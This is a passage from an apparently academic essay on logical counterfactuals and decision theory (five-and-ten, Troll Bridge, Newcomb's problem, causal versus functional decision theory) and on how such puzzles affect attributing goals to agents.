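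Making the agent slightly uncertain about whether it faces the five-and-ten problem does not eliminate spurious proofs either. An agent that is only 95 per cent sure can still prove that *if* it faces the problem, taking the $10 pays nothing, so the usual difficulty remains in that case.

### Trying each action now and then

An agent could also find out what the $10 pays by taking it. Under a rule called *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes every action with some small probability ε, regardless of what it expects the action to yield. Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this solves the five-and-ten problem for his market-based agent. The rich trader who bets that the $10 is worthless now loses money whenever the agent explores, and in the long run the agent takes the $10 on all but a small share of rounds.

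The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat exploring as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making this prediction impossible by having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploration is dangerous when one of the actions is disastrous. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking that action at each decision has a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in a thousand decisions.

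A less obvious difficulty is that the agent may now take an action either because it expects the most from it or because the exploration rule requires it, and the results may differ. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and he is a superb judge of character or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only when it explores, he may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off. Stealing therefore looks profitable in the agent's records, but stealing regularly would be a bad idea because the interviewer would see that the agent is untrustworthy.

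In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent does, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose, for example, that the agent departs from its usual choice once in a hundred rounds, and the reward is $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5.

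| The agent's usual choice | Pay for the usual choice | Pay when it explores the other bill |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| $10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

In both rows, the agent finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more. It learns to take the $10 and ends up with $11 a round, although an agent that usually took the $5 would get $104. Its records are accurate, but exploring shows it what happens when it takes a bill unexpectedly, and the reward depends on which bill it usually takes.

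This matters for the goal test because an explored action has no goal. The agent would have taken it whatever the payoff, so both the prevention and the guarantee versions of the test classify all its results as side effects. When we use such a round to fill in what would have happened if the agent had taken the other bill, we are using an action with a different explanation. This causes no problem in the plain five-and-ten problem, because a $10 bill is worth $10 even to someone who picked it at random, so exploration supplies the comparison the test needs. In the guard's case, we would have to choose between the answer for a random theft and the answer for a theft by an agent that steals because stealing is profitable.

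An agent can also choose when to explore. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski would drop forced exploration, because it would eventually make an agent press a button that destroys the world, if it had one. He prefers an agent that tries an action only when what it might learn is worth the expected loss. Under the guarantee version of the test, information is one of this agent's goals, since it would not run the experiment if it were going to get the information anyway. However, an agent that expects a bad enough result from taking the $10 may never try it.

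### Playing chicken

For agents that search for proofs, the counterpart of exploration is the *chicken rule*, which Benson-Tilsen traces to Vladimir Nesov. Before it looks at payoffs, the agent tries to prove, for each action, that it will *not* take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. The rule is named after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

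The rule removes the spurious proof about the $10, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only truths:

1. Suppose there were a proof that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing.
2. From the universe's program, there is also a proof that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10.
3. Together, these prove that the agent does not take the $10.
4. By the chicken rule, the agent then takes the $10.
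5. So Peano arithmetic has proved something false, which contradicts the assumption.

The agent never uses the rule, because the proof that would trigger it does not exist. The rule works by making certain facts about the agent unprovable.

Another way to get the same protection is to search for proofs of the best outcome first. Soares and Fallenstein give this algorithm:

```
Agent:
    for each outcome, from best to worst:
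        for each action:
            if Peano arithmetic proves (Agent = action → Universe = outcome),
                return that action
    return the first action in alphabetical order
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent begins with the outcome of $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields $10. No such proof exists, because if one did, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, and the proof's conclusion would be false. The agent then looks for a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, finds one and takes the $10.

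Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent that uses this algorithm on *itself* gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take some action. By explosion, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search ends in its first round. The agent can't return that action, so it returns another that provably leads to the best outcome. It takes this second action and so gets that outcome. If Peano arithmetic does not rule out any action in this way, every conditional the agent finds is genuine.

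Benson-Tilsen's agent, which works through a list of payoffs for each action, must similarly start every list with a number at least as high as any payoff it could get. He proves that no other way of ordering the lists guarantees the best result for an agent that knows only which actions and payoffs are possible.

The counterfactual test shows the improvement. The original agent took the $5 whenever the $5 paid 5 or 10, whatever the $10 paid. The repaired agent takes whichever bill pays more when we alter the payoffs. It would not take the $10 if the $10 paid nothing, and it has no reason to prefer the $10 if the $5 pays as much, so money is a goal under both versions of the test. We can establish this by changing the universe's program, without supposing that the agent returned something it does not.

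The guarantee has limits. The algorithm needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define the best action, not build anything. If payoffs depend on chance, there may be no proof that any action leads to any particular outcome. Peano arithmetic may also be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. Finally, the guarantee holds only when the agent evaluates its own options, not when an observer applies the algorithm to someone else's program, such as the one that always returns "Low".

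Benson-Tilsen writes that an agent following the chicken rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he does not know whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its program. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the natural version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework he considers, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small value.

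The main difficulty for our purposes is explaining why an agent with the chicken rule *would* have taken the $5. Its program allows only two explanations: either it proved that it would not take the $5 and the chicken rule made it do so, or it proved that the $5 pays at least as much as the $10. Either proof would have a false conclusion, so if we keep the program fixed and suppose that the agent takes the $5, we must also suppose that arithmetic fails. As with exploration, the supposed action has a very different explanation from an ordinary choice, and someone could exploit this by making the payoff depend on the explanation.

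### Short proofs and long ones

The first proof an agent finds is often the sensible one, so the length of a proof might indicate whether a conditional is genuine. Garrabrant conjectured that if "if A then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A then not B", then B really would be true if A were. He did not formally define "much shorter" or "really".

The conjecture works quite well for a program that picks primes. Suppose the program rejects any number with a divisor other than 1 and itself, and we give it a prime with several hundred digits. "If this number had such a divisor, the program would reject it" follows from the program's text in a few lines. "If this number had such a divisor, the program would still pick it" is provable only by explosion, which requires a proof that the number is prime, and that proof is much longer. The conjecture therefore favours the first conditional and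 identifies primality as a goal.

The conjecture does less well on properties that are easy to check. If the number is a sum of two squares, we can prove it by writing down the squares and adding them up. Supposing that it is not a sum of two squares then gives a contradiction, from which anything follows (the principle of explosion). So there is a fairly short proof that the program would reject the number in that case, and another that it would still pick it. Neither proof need be much shorter than the other, so the conjecture gives no clear verdict on a property we took to be clearly a side effect.

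The five-and-ten problem also gives some reason for doubt, since a spurious proof can be shorter than an honest one when the universe does a long calculation. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a more striking case:

```
Universe:
    if Agent = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent, return 10
        otherwise, return 0
    otherwise, return 5

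Agent:
    if Peano arithmetic proves (Agent = 1 → Universe = 10), return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that the agent would get 10 if it took action 1. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is *in*consistent. As a result, it proves that the agent would get 0. In outline:

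1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then it has found a proof that action 1 yields 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that the agent finds this proof, so it proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Putting these together, it proves that the universe returns 10.
4. The universe returns 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the universe returns 0.

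So there is a proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", but not of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10". If the second statement had a proof, the agent would take action 1, and steps 2 to 5 would follow. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. By Garrabrant's conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

The counterexample also works if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length, which answers a possible objection that it unfairly compares a proof with no proof at all. In this version, there is a short proof that action 1 yields 0 and also a proof that it yields 10, since we can run the agent, see that it doesn't take action 1 and apply explosion. But the second proof has to be longer than the agent's limit, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

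The problem starts in step 1, where we infer from the action that the proof search succeeded, even though the search causes the action. The inference is valid, but we don't usually work out what would have happened by reasoning from effect to cause. In a causal model, intervening on the action would cut its link to the proof search. The counterexample shows that proof length does not substitute for that cut.

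A goal test that uses these conditionals gives the bizarre result that the agent takes action 2 partly to keep arithmetic consistent. Action 2 is worth 5 to the agent, and action 1 is supposedly worth 0 because it comes with an inconsistent arithmetic. If we guaranteed that arithmetic would stay consistent, action 1 would be worth 10. This repeats the mistake about the damaged circuits, although a ray could at least damage circuits, and it could not make arithmetic inconsistent.

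Work on proof length has continued. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revives the conjecture with a related measure, but according to an update at the top, this version fails too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds conditionals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, which requires generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

### The Troll Bridge problem

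Demski presents a similar puzzle as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and not crossing is worth 0. The results are due to Sam Eisenstat.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. We can simplify the agent so that it crosses if it can prove that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise stays where it is. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic proves C if it can prove that C is true whenever C has a proof:

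1. Suppose C has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From its program, the agent has found a proof that crossing is worth 10.
3. Since crossing can't be worth both 10 and −10, there is also a proof that the agent does not cross.
4. But Peano arithmetic can check that the agent found its proof, so it proves that the agent *does* cross.
5. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
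6. So if C has a proof, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C has a proof.

The agent stays where it is. That choice is defensible, because its safety here depends on its own logic being sound, and an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that. But its reason for staying seems crazy. It goes beyond failing to prove that the bridge is safe and proves that the bridge would blow up, as though walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent.

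An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, since it could accept a small risk of faulty logic. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever it proves and follows a chicken rule, which makes it take either action, crossing or staying, if it gives that action probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value and stays in a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

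Suppose again that C has a proof. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, which is less than 0, so expected value gives it no reason to cross. If it crosses, it does so because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So C is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. The agent is certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it does not cross.

The agent would stay put even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it assigns a probability of 1 to the explosion if it crosses. Yet if it crossed because it expected to be safe, it would be safe. Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, since a troll who counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross can punish that too. Demski says that a logical inductor that explores might cross safely many times, collecting 10 points each time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

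Although it is easy to invent a troll that defeats any given agent, Demski distinguishes Troll Bridge from unfair problems in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. A learner that does no logical reasoning may also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but only if it starts with a low estimate of crossing's value. If the troll punished every possible way of deciding to cross, the agent could do nothing. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, even though there is a sensible way to do so.

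In this puzzle, the chicken rule lets the agent reason "I would only cross if my logic had failed", and the troll makes that reasoning self-fulfilling. But dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem than trolls.

### Counterfactuals as the agent's own judgements

Demski proposes that we stop deriving counterfactuals from anything else. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a *subjective* theory in which an agent has expectations about what would happen if it took each action, in addition to its ordinary beliefs. Demski compares this with probability theory, which requires the chances of rain and no rain to add up to 1 but does not determine how likely rain is. On his view, we should look for similar rules that rational counterfactual expectations have to obey, rather than one correct procedure that produces them.

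The Troll Bridge argument depends on the premise that an agent will not cross if it has proved that crossing is bad. This premise fails if the agent chooses by counterfactual expectations that need not follow its proofs. Such an agent can suppose that C has a proof and still expect 10 from crossing.

In its most permissive form, the theory's only firm rule is that a counterfactual about the action the agent really takes must match what really happens. Demski thinks this is too permissive. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones (what it expects *given that* it takes the action), someone can offer it a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it will accept but is sure to lose on overall. He concludes that the two kinds of expectation should be equal, but conditional expectations are what failed at the bridge.

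His solution is that the conditional and counterfactual expectations should be equal without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent at the bridge expects 10 from crossing on both counts. Under the argument's assumption that C has a proof, the conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation stays at 10, so the agent crosses for a good reason and the troll leaves the bridge alone. The argument therefore fails to prove C. Since C has no proof, the conditional expectation never actually drops, and the two stay equal.

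The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that the troll would then punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, while agents that do decide that way never cross. No agent could cross, so the puzzle would disappear.

This seems to me the most promising of the repairs for an agent, but nobody has shown that it works.

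 Demski says himself that he has not yet constructed an agent whose two kinds of expectation stay equal in this way.

The theory would help identify the agent's goals, because it gives the agent real beliefs about its other options. The original five-and-ten agent had only a material conditional about the $10, which made it hard to call the agent mistaken. If an agent instead takes the $5 because it expects the $10 to pay nothing, it is in the same position as Alice with her plastic plants. It wants money but is wrong about how to get it, and Ward and colleagues' subjective definition counts the money as its goal. To apply that definition, we only need to know what the agent expects, so we don't have to suppose anything impossible ourselves.

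The answer is only as reliable as the agent's expectations, though, and the permissive theory doesn't require that they ever be corrected. If the agent never takes the $10, its expectations about taking it never have to be accurate. The test can then show what the agent was trying to do, but not what it would have achieved by doing something else.

### When the agent knows the result of a calculation

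The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* remains even if the agent knows exactly what each bill pays. Garrabrant imagines a predictor that is far more powerful than the agent but doesn't know the value of a bit that the agent knows. The predictor considers 0 and 1 equally likely. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 *when the bit is 0*.

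With a reward of $100, the possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

The last policy is best, but Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. When the bit is 0, there is no reward to earn, so it takes the larger bill. When the bit is 1, a reward is available, but the agent cannot control what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Garrabrant compares this with poker, where a player does better overall if her behaviour hides her cards, even though this means doing worse on particular hands.

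An updateless agent solves the problem by choosing a policy as if it had not yet seen the bit, which requires going back to the probabilities it started with. A logical inductor has no suitable starting point, because it begins with poor estimates and improves them as it calculates. Garrabrant does not know how to combine updatelessness with logical induction. He thinks failing the problem is a bad sign for any decision theory, because an agent that fails it would want to rewrite itself to behave differently before it learns the bit.

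When the bit is 0, an agent that follows the best policy takes the $5 and leaves the $10. If we consider only this occasion, no outcome explains the choice, because taking the $10 would have been better for the agent even with no outcome guaranteed. Ward and colleagues' full definition can explain it because it compares whole policies. Always taking the $10 is worth 10 on average, but it would be worth 60 if the reward were guaranteed when the bit is 1, which is more than the best policy's 57.50. So the agent takes the $5 for the sake of a reward that it can get only when the bit is 1.

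If a coin decides the bit, both cases are possible and the comparison is straightforward. But the bit can also come from a calculation that the agent has finished and the predictor has not, such as working out whether a distant digit of pi is odd. One of the table's two columns then describes a logical impossibility. When the digit makes the bit 0, the reward that explains the agent's choice exists only in that column.

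## Judging the agent from outside, with copies and predictors

An agent in the five-and-ten problem has to reason about a choice that its own program settles. An outside observer who only wants to know what the agent acts for seems to have an easier task. She can look at the universe's program, see that one bill pays $5 and the other $10, and conclude that an agent that takes the $5 gives up an extra $5. She can do this because she treats the agent's action as an input, whose value isn't fixed by logic.

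Demski and Garrabrant describe this outside view in *Embedded Agency*. Someone who sets up a decision problem can easily write down the right counterfactuals for it. They describe the problem, then supply an agent, and if that agent does badly, they try another. The universe is a function with a hole for the agent, and each agent put there produces a definite result. An agent inside the universe can't do this, because it can't observe the function that links its action to its payoff.

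If the outside view is sound, the counterfactual test needs no logical counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened had the agent taken the $10, we fill the hole with a program that takes the $10. Such programs exist, so we don't have to suppose anything impossible. The outside view would also justify the formal tests that leave the decision free to take any value.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that judging an agent from outside settles the matter. In their view, most of the difficulty lies in dividing the world into an agent and an environment with a hole where the agent goes, and the observer has already done this before she asks her first question. They consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that the way we set up problems misleads us into thinking there are. Even then, they say, we would still have to explain how intelligent agents make decisions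 in the real world, where nobody has made this division for them. An observer who only wants to ascribe goals doesn't need to explain that, but she still has to separate the agent from its environment.

### Which part of the world is the action?

In the five-and-ten problem, we can find the hole by looking for the word "Agent" in the universe's program. But a clever enough compiler (software that translates programs into a form a machine can run) might work out in advance that the agent takes the $5 and replace both programs with the single instruction "return 5". The new program gives the same result but has no hole.

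Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate physical description of a computer mentions transistors, not actions. Someone has to choose a part of the machine and call what happens there the agent's action, which gets harder if the agent spreads itself over several machines. They also mention an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to look for a circuit that oscillates. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio, amplifying oscillating signals from nearby computers. A diagram with the circuit in one box and the room in another would leave out the connection that made the circuit work.

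Which goals we can find depends on what we count as the agent's action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat, and for which some actions take more computation than others. Suppose its program gives a rough answer whenever calculating the exact one might overheat the machine. If only the printed answer counts as the action, setting it by hand doesn't change the temperature, so staying cool can't be a goal. If the calculation counts as well, giving the exact answer would have heated the machine, so staying cool is the obvious goal.

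This vagueness seems more of a nuisance than an objection. People's actions have vague boundaries too, and nobody thinks we need to know exactly where Alice's watering begins to say what it is for. For most programs, everyone would draw the line in about the same place.

### A program that always returns "Low"

Even after finding the action, the observer can make a mistake by leaving the program's text in her description of the world. This caused the error with the program that always returns "Low", where "High" yields 3, "Med" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. Suppose she uses the algorithm that searches for proofs of the best outcome first, and considers "Med" before "High". The program provably does not return "Med", so by explosion she can prove that if it does, it gets 3. She then stops searching and names "Med" as the best option. Had she considered the options alphabetically, she would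 have tried "High" first and been right by luck.

Such proofs do no harm when the algorithm evaluates its own options. But this observer's conclusions have no effect on the program, so being outside the agent is not enough to protect her from them.

The mistake would carry over to a test of the program's goals. She would think it gives up 2 by returning "Low" instead of "Med", when it gives up only 1. If she had searched for the *worst* outcome first, she would have found proofs that "Med" and "High" each pay 1. "Low" would then look as good as any other option, and she could mistake the program for one that maximizes money.

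The remedy is to replace the program with an input. The payoff is then an ordinary function with three possible inputs, and Soares and Fallenstein's example is no longer a problem.

That shows which option was best, but not whether the program was choosing at all. In their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a decision algorithm has to be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one. The counterfactual test gives a sensible answer for both the program and the rock. Neither acts for the sake of a payoff, because the output of the program and the writing on the rock stay "Low" however we change the payoffs.

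### One program in two places

The outside view becomes less straightforward when the same program occurs more than once. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version in which both players are the same deterministic program, and each knows this. Each of them gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
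|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **It defects** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that both cooperate. What did the first one cooperate for?

According to *causal decision theory*, which Soares and Fallenstein call the modern academic standard, an agent should judge an action by what the action causes. Neither player's action causes the other's, so to work out the alternative, we change the first player's action and leave the second's alone. If the second player cooperates with probability p, then

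- cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p, and
- defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Cooperating lowers the first player's payoff by 1 whatever p is, so it can't have cooperated to raise that payoff. The second player also cooperated and got 2, but would have got 0 if the first had defected, so by this comparison the first player looks like an altruist.

According to functional decision theory, an agent should instead ask what would happen if its decision function had a different output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that the theory assumes separate implementations of one function give the same output, even in counterfactuals. If the shared program returned "defect", both players would defect. So cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, and the first player's own payoff passes the counterfactual test. If the player were sure of getting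 2 anyway, it would have no reason to cooperate.

Soares and Fallenstein call this cooperation selfish, since each agent wants only the higher of the two symmetrical payoffs. The second comparison makes self-interest a possible explanation, which the first had ruled out, but it doesn't show that the program is selfish. Changing the shared output affects both players equally, so a program that cared only about its twin would also cooperate.

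If both players defect, the two comparisons again disagree:

| What both players do | If we change one player's action | If we change the shared output |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperating costs that player 1 and gains the other 2 | Cooperating gains each player 1 |
| Defect | Defecting gains that player 1 and costs the other 2 | Defecting costs each player 1 |

Defection looks selfish in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it looks like a way for the program to hurt itself and its twin.

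An observer outside the game can try to avoid the dispute over logical counterfactuals by replacing the agent's program, but she has to decide whether to replace it in one player or both. Soares and Fallenstein describe both cases. Someone who wants a player to do well should make it defect if she reprograms it alone after the copying, but should make it cooperate if she writes the program before the copying. The players run different programs in the first case and the same new program in the second. Both cases are logically possible, so the two goal ascriptions can conflict even when nobody uses a logical counterfactual.

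Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out counterfactuals. The cooperation we observed fits at least two such targets. The program may care about its own payoff and compare options in the functional way, or it may care about the other player's payoff and compare them in the causal way. We would have to know which target the program has to apply Ward and colleagues' subjective definition, because that definition is based on the agent's own model.

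An observer who is wrong about how an agent makes decisions may also think its preferences have changed when they haven't. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a selfish agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself. Before it is copied, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it won't make the change after the copying, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same throughout, but an observer who judged it by the functional comparison would conclude that it had stopped caring about its payoff.

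### Newcomb's problem

A predictor can cause the same disagreement even when there is no second player for the agent to be kind to. In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and she has already left.

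Suppose the agent takes only B, a choice known as *one-boxing*. In the causal comparison, we change its choice and keep the contents of the boxes fixed. Whatever B contains, leaving A behind costs the agent $1,000, so by this comparison it didn't one-box for the money. A causal diagram of the problem has no arrow from the choice to the contents of B, so by Ward and colleagues' result about diagrams, a full box B can't have been the agent's goal. An observer would have to look for some other motive, such as wanting the predictor to be right.

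In the functional comparison, the prediction varies with the output of the agent's program:

- One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

If the agent were sure that the box had a 99 per cent chance of being full whatever it did, taking both boxes would be worth $991,000, and it would have no reason to leave A behind. So it one-boxed to get the million. An agent that takes both boxes does so for an extra $1,000 according to the causal comparison, but gives up $979,000 on average according to the functional one.

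Causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes by pointing out that nothing the agent does now can change what is in B. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an analogy these theorists use, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Quitting would be evidence that a smoker doesn't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove the lesion. In the same way, one-boxing is evidence that B is full but doesn't fill it. If one-boxers still end up richer, these theorists say, that is because the predictor rewards irrational people.

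A causal decision theorist can say that one-boxers want the million but are wrong about how to get it, as Alice is when she waters plastic plants. The causal comparison rules out the million as a goal only if we use a model that the theorist considers accurate. In the agent's own model, the choice may well affect B.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that giving up smoking would be pointless, but they think a predictor differs from a lesion because she reasons about the agent. If her model of the agent is accurate, it works rather like the agent's twin. They say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Two calculators working out the same sum are an example, but the colours of two calculators that happen to be pink don't depend on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-box if she could do so before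 the prediction, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

As with the twins, we can ask what another program would have earned in the agent's place. A one-boxing program earns more if we swap it in before the predictor studies the agent, but a two-boxing program earns more if we swap it in afterwards. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, suggests that functional decision theory could likewise suppose that the agent runs a different algorithm. He thinks the theory needs logical impossibilities only when an agent is certain which function it is running. Few people are ever certain of that, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

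Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of their theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They conclude that this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor predicts the function that the agent really uses, so for the prediction to match the choice, the agent has to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently, which requires the same impossible supposition as before.

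Whether this matters to an observer depends on how the prediction came about. If the predictor studied this particular agent, a different program in the agent would have led her to a different prediction through ordinary causes. But Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine humans and aliens independently inventing arithmetic and building calculators on different sides of the universe. Suppose they likewise wrote the same decision program, and the two copies now play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing what one side wrote would not affect the other side's copy. To make both copies change together, we have to suppose either two separate changes that happen to match, which looks arbitrary, or that the program itself returns an output that it doesn't actually return, which is a logical counterfactual.

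### A bomb and an appointment with Death

Both comparisons can ascribe implausible goals to an agent. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note explaining this.

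Functional decision theory recommends Left. If the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in that box, so the agent would save $100 at a tiny risk. MacAskill considers this very implausible, because the agent knows exactly what will happen to her if she takes either box.

It is equally awkward when read as a description of someone's goals. If we saw a woman read the note and reach for the bomb, we would think that she wanted to die or had misunderstood, not that she was saving $100. A functional decision theorist could answer that we should judge her policy, and that almost everyone with this policy finds no bomb and keeps the $100. That may explain why she has the policy, but it is a strange account of what she is trying to achieve as she reaches into the box.

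The causal comparison has trouble with an old story about Death, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous among decision theorists. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, Death, who predicts people's movements perfectly, meets a woman in Damascus and tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be in whichever city she chooses. Fleeing would cost her the equivalent of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000.

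The causal comparison changes her action but not Death's. If she stays in Damascus, Death is there, so she would have survived by fleeing. If she flees to Aleppo, Death is there instead, so she would have survived by staying. Whatever she does, this comparison implies that she gave up her life, as if she didn't value it. The functional comparison gives the natural answer that she dies either way and stays to save the $1,000.

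Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both comparisons involve something impossible. In the causal comparison, a perfect predictor makes a wrong prediction, and in the functional one, the agent's program returns an output that it doesn't actually return. So we can't use impossibility to choose between them.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, proposes settling the dispute between decision theories by seeing which gets agents the most utility. This may be a good way to choose a theory for an agent we are building, but it doesn't help us find out what an existing agent wants, because we would already need to know the agent's goals to measure its utility.

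### Which facts vary with a program's output?

The functional comparison requires knowing everything that would be different if the program's output were different. This is easiest for identical copies. Soares and Fallenstein ask how we would recognise a copy written in a foreign programming language, or one that someone had disguised on purpose. They also ask what happens to programs that tend to give the same output as the agent's program without referring to it, and to other agents that act on a rough idea of what the agent will do.

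Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general answer. Their theory takes a diagram of these connections as given. Researchers can work out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but they have no comparable method for connections of this wider kind. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory.

The gap matters for goal ascriptions because they can depend on how closely two programs are connected. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. More generally, if the opponent does the same with probability q, then

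- cooperating is worth 2q, and
- defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Cooperating is worth more than defecting only if q is above 75 per cent. If q is 80 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent may be cooperating for its own benefit. If q is 70 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6, so cooperating looks like a sacrifice.

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the problem states q. Nobody has said how to find q for two programs that are merely similar. We can't count how often they have agreed in the past, because the lesion and the love of smoking are also correlated, and functional decision theory is meant to ignore such correlations. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and rapidly less over programs that resemble it less closely, and then ask how this would work.

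MacAskill says that without an account of these connections, functional decision theory is less a new theory than a "promissory note". He also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign marks positive numbers in that country, but different algorithms if it means what it means to us.

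The example seems less damaging than MacAskill suggests. The two displays vary together on either reading, so we can work out one from the other. An opponent that always did the opposite of the agent would also depend on the agent's output, whether or not we said it ran the same program. MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. Under some contrived way of matching physical states to steps of a calculation, part of the US economy might turn out to be running the agent's algorithm. If the economy then had to change with the agent's output, the comparison would include gains and losses unrelated to the choice. Ruling out contrived matches requires a general account that nobody has given.

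MacAskill also notes that a predictor may know nothing about the agent's algorithm. It might go by nationality, for example, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to take both boxes. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, nationality is merely correlated with the choice, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its prediction.

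For goal ascriptions, treating the two predictors differently seems right. A predictor who went by nationality would have filled a Scottish agent's box whatever program we gave the agent, so one-boxing does nothing to get the million. Cases between the two are harder. MacAskill imagines a series of processes that starts with something like a lesion and gradually becomes more like a predictor who reasons about the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the theory's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one. By the functional comparison, the agent could not have been acting for the million before that change, but the million would be its goal afterward, even if it knew nothing about the change. We can avoid that result by using the agent's own beliefs about the predictor, but then we need to find out what those beliefs are.

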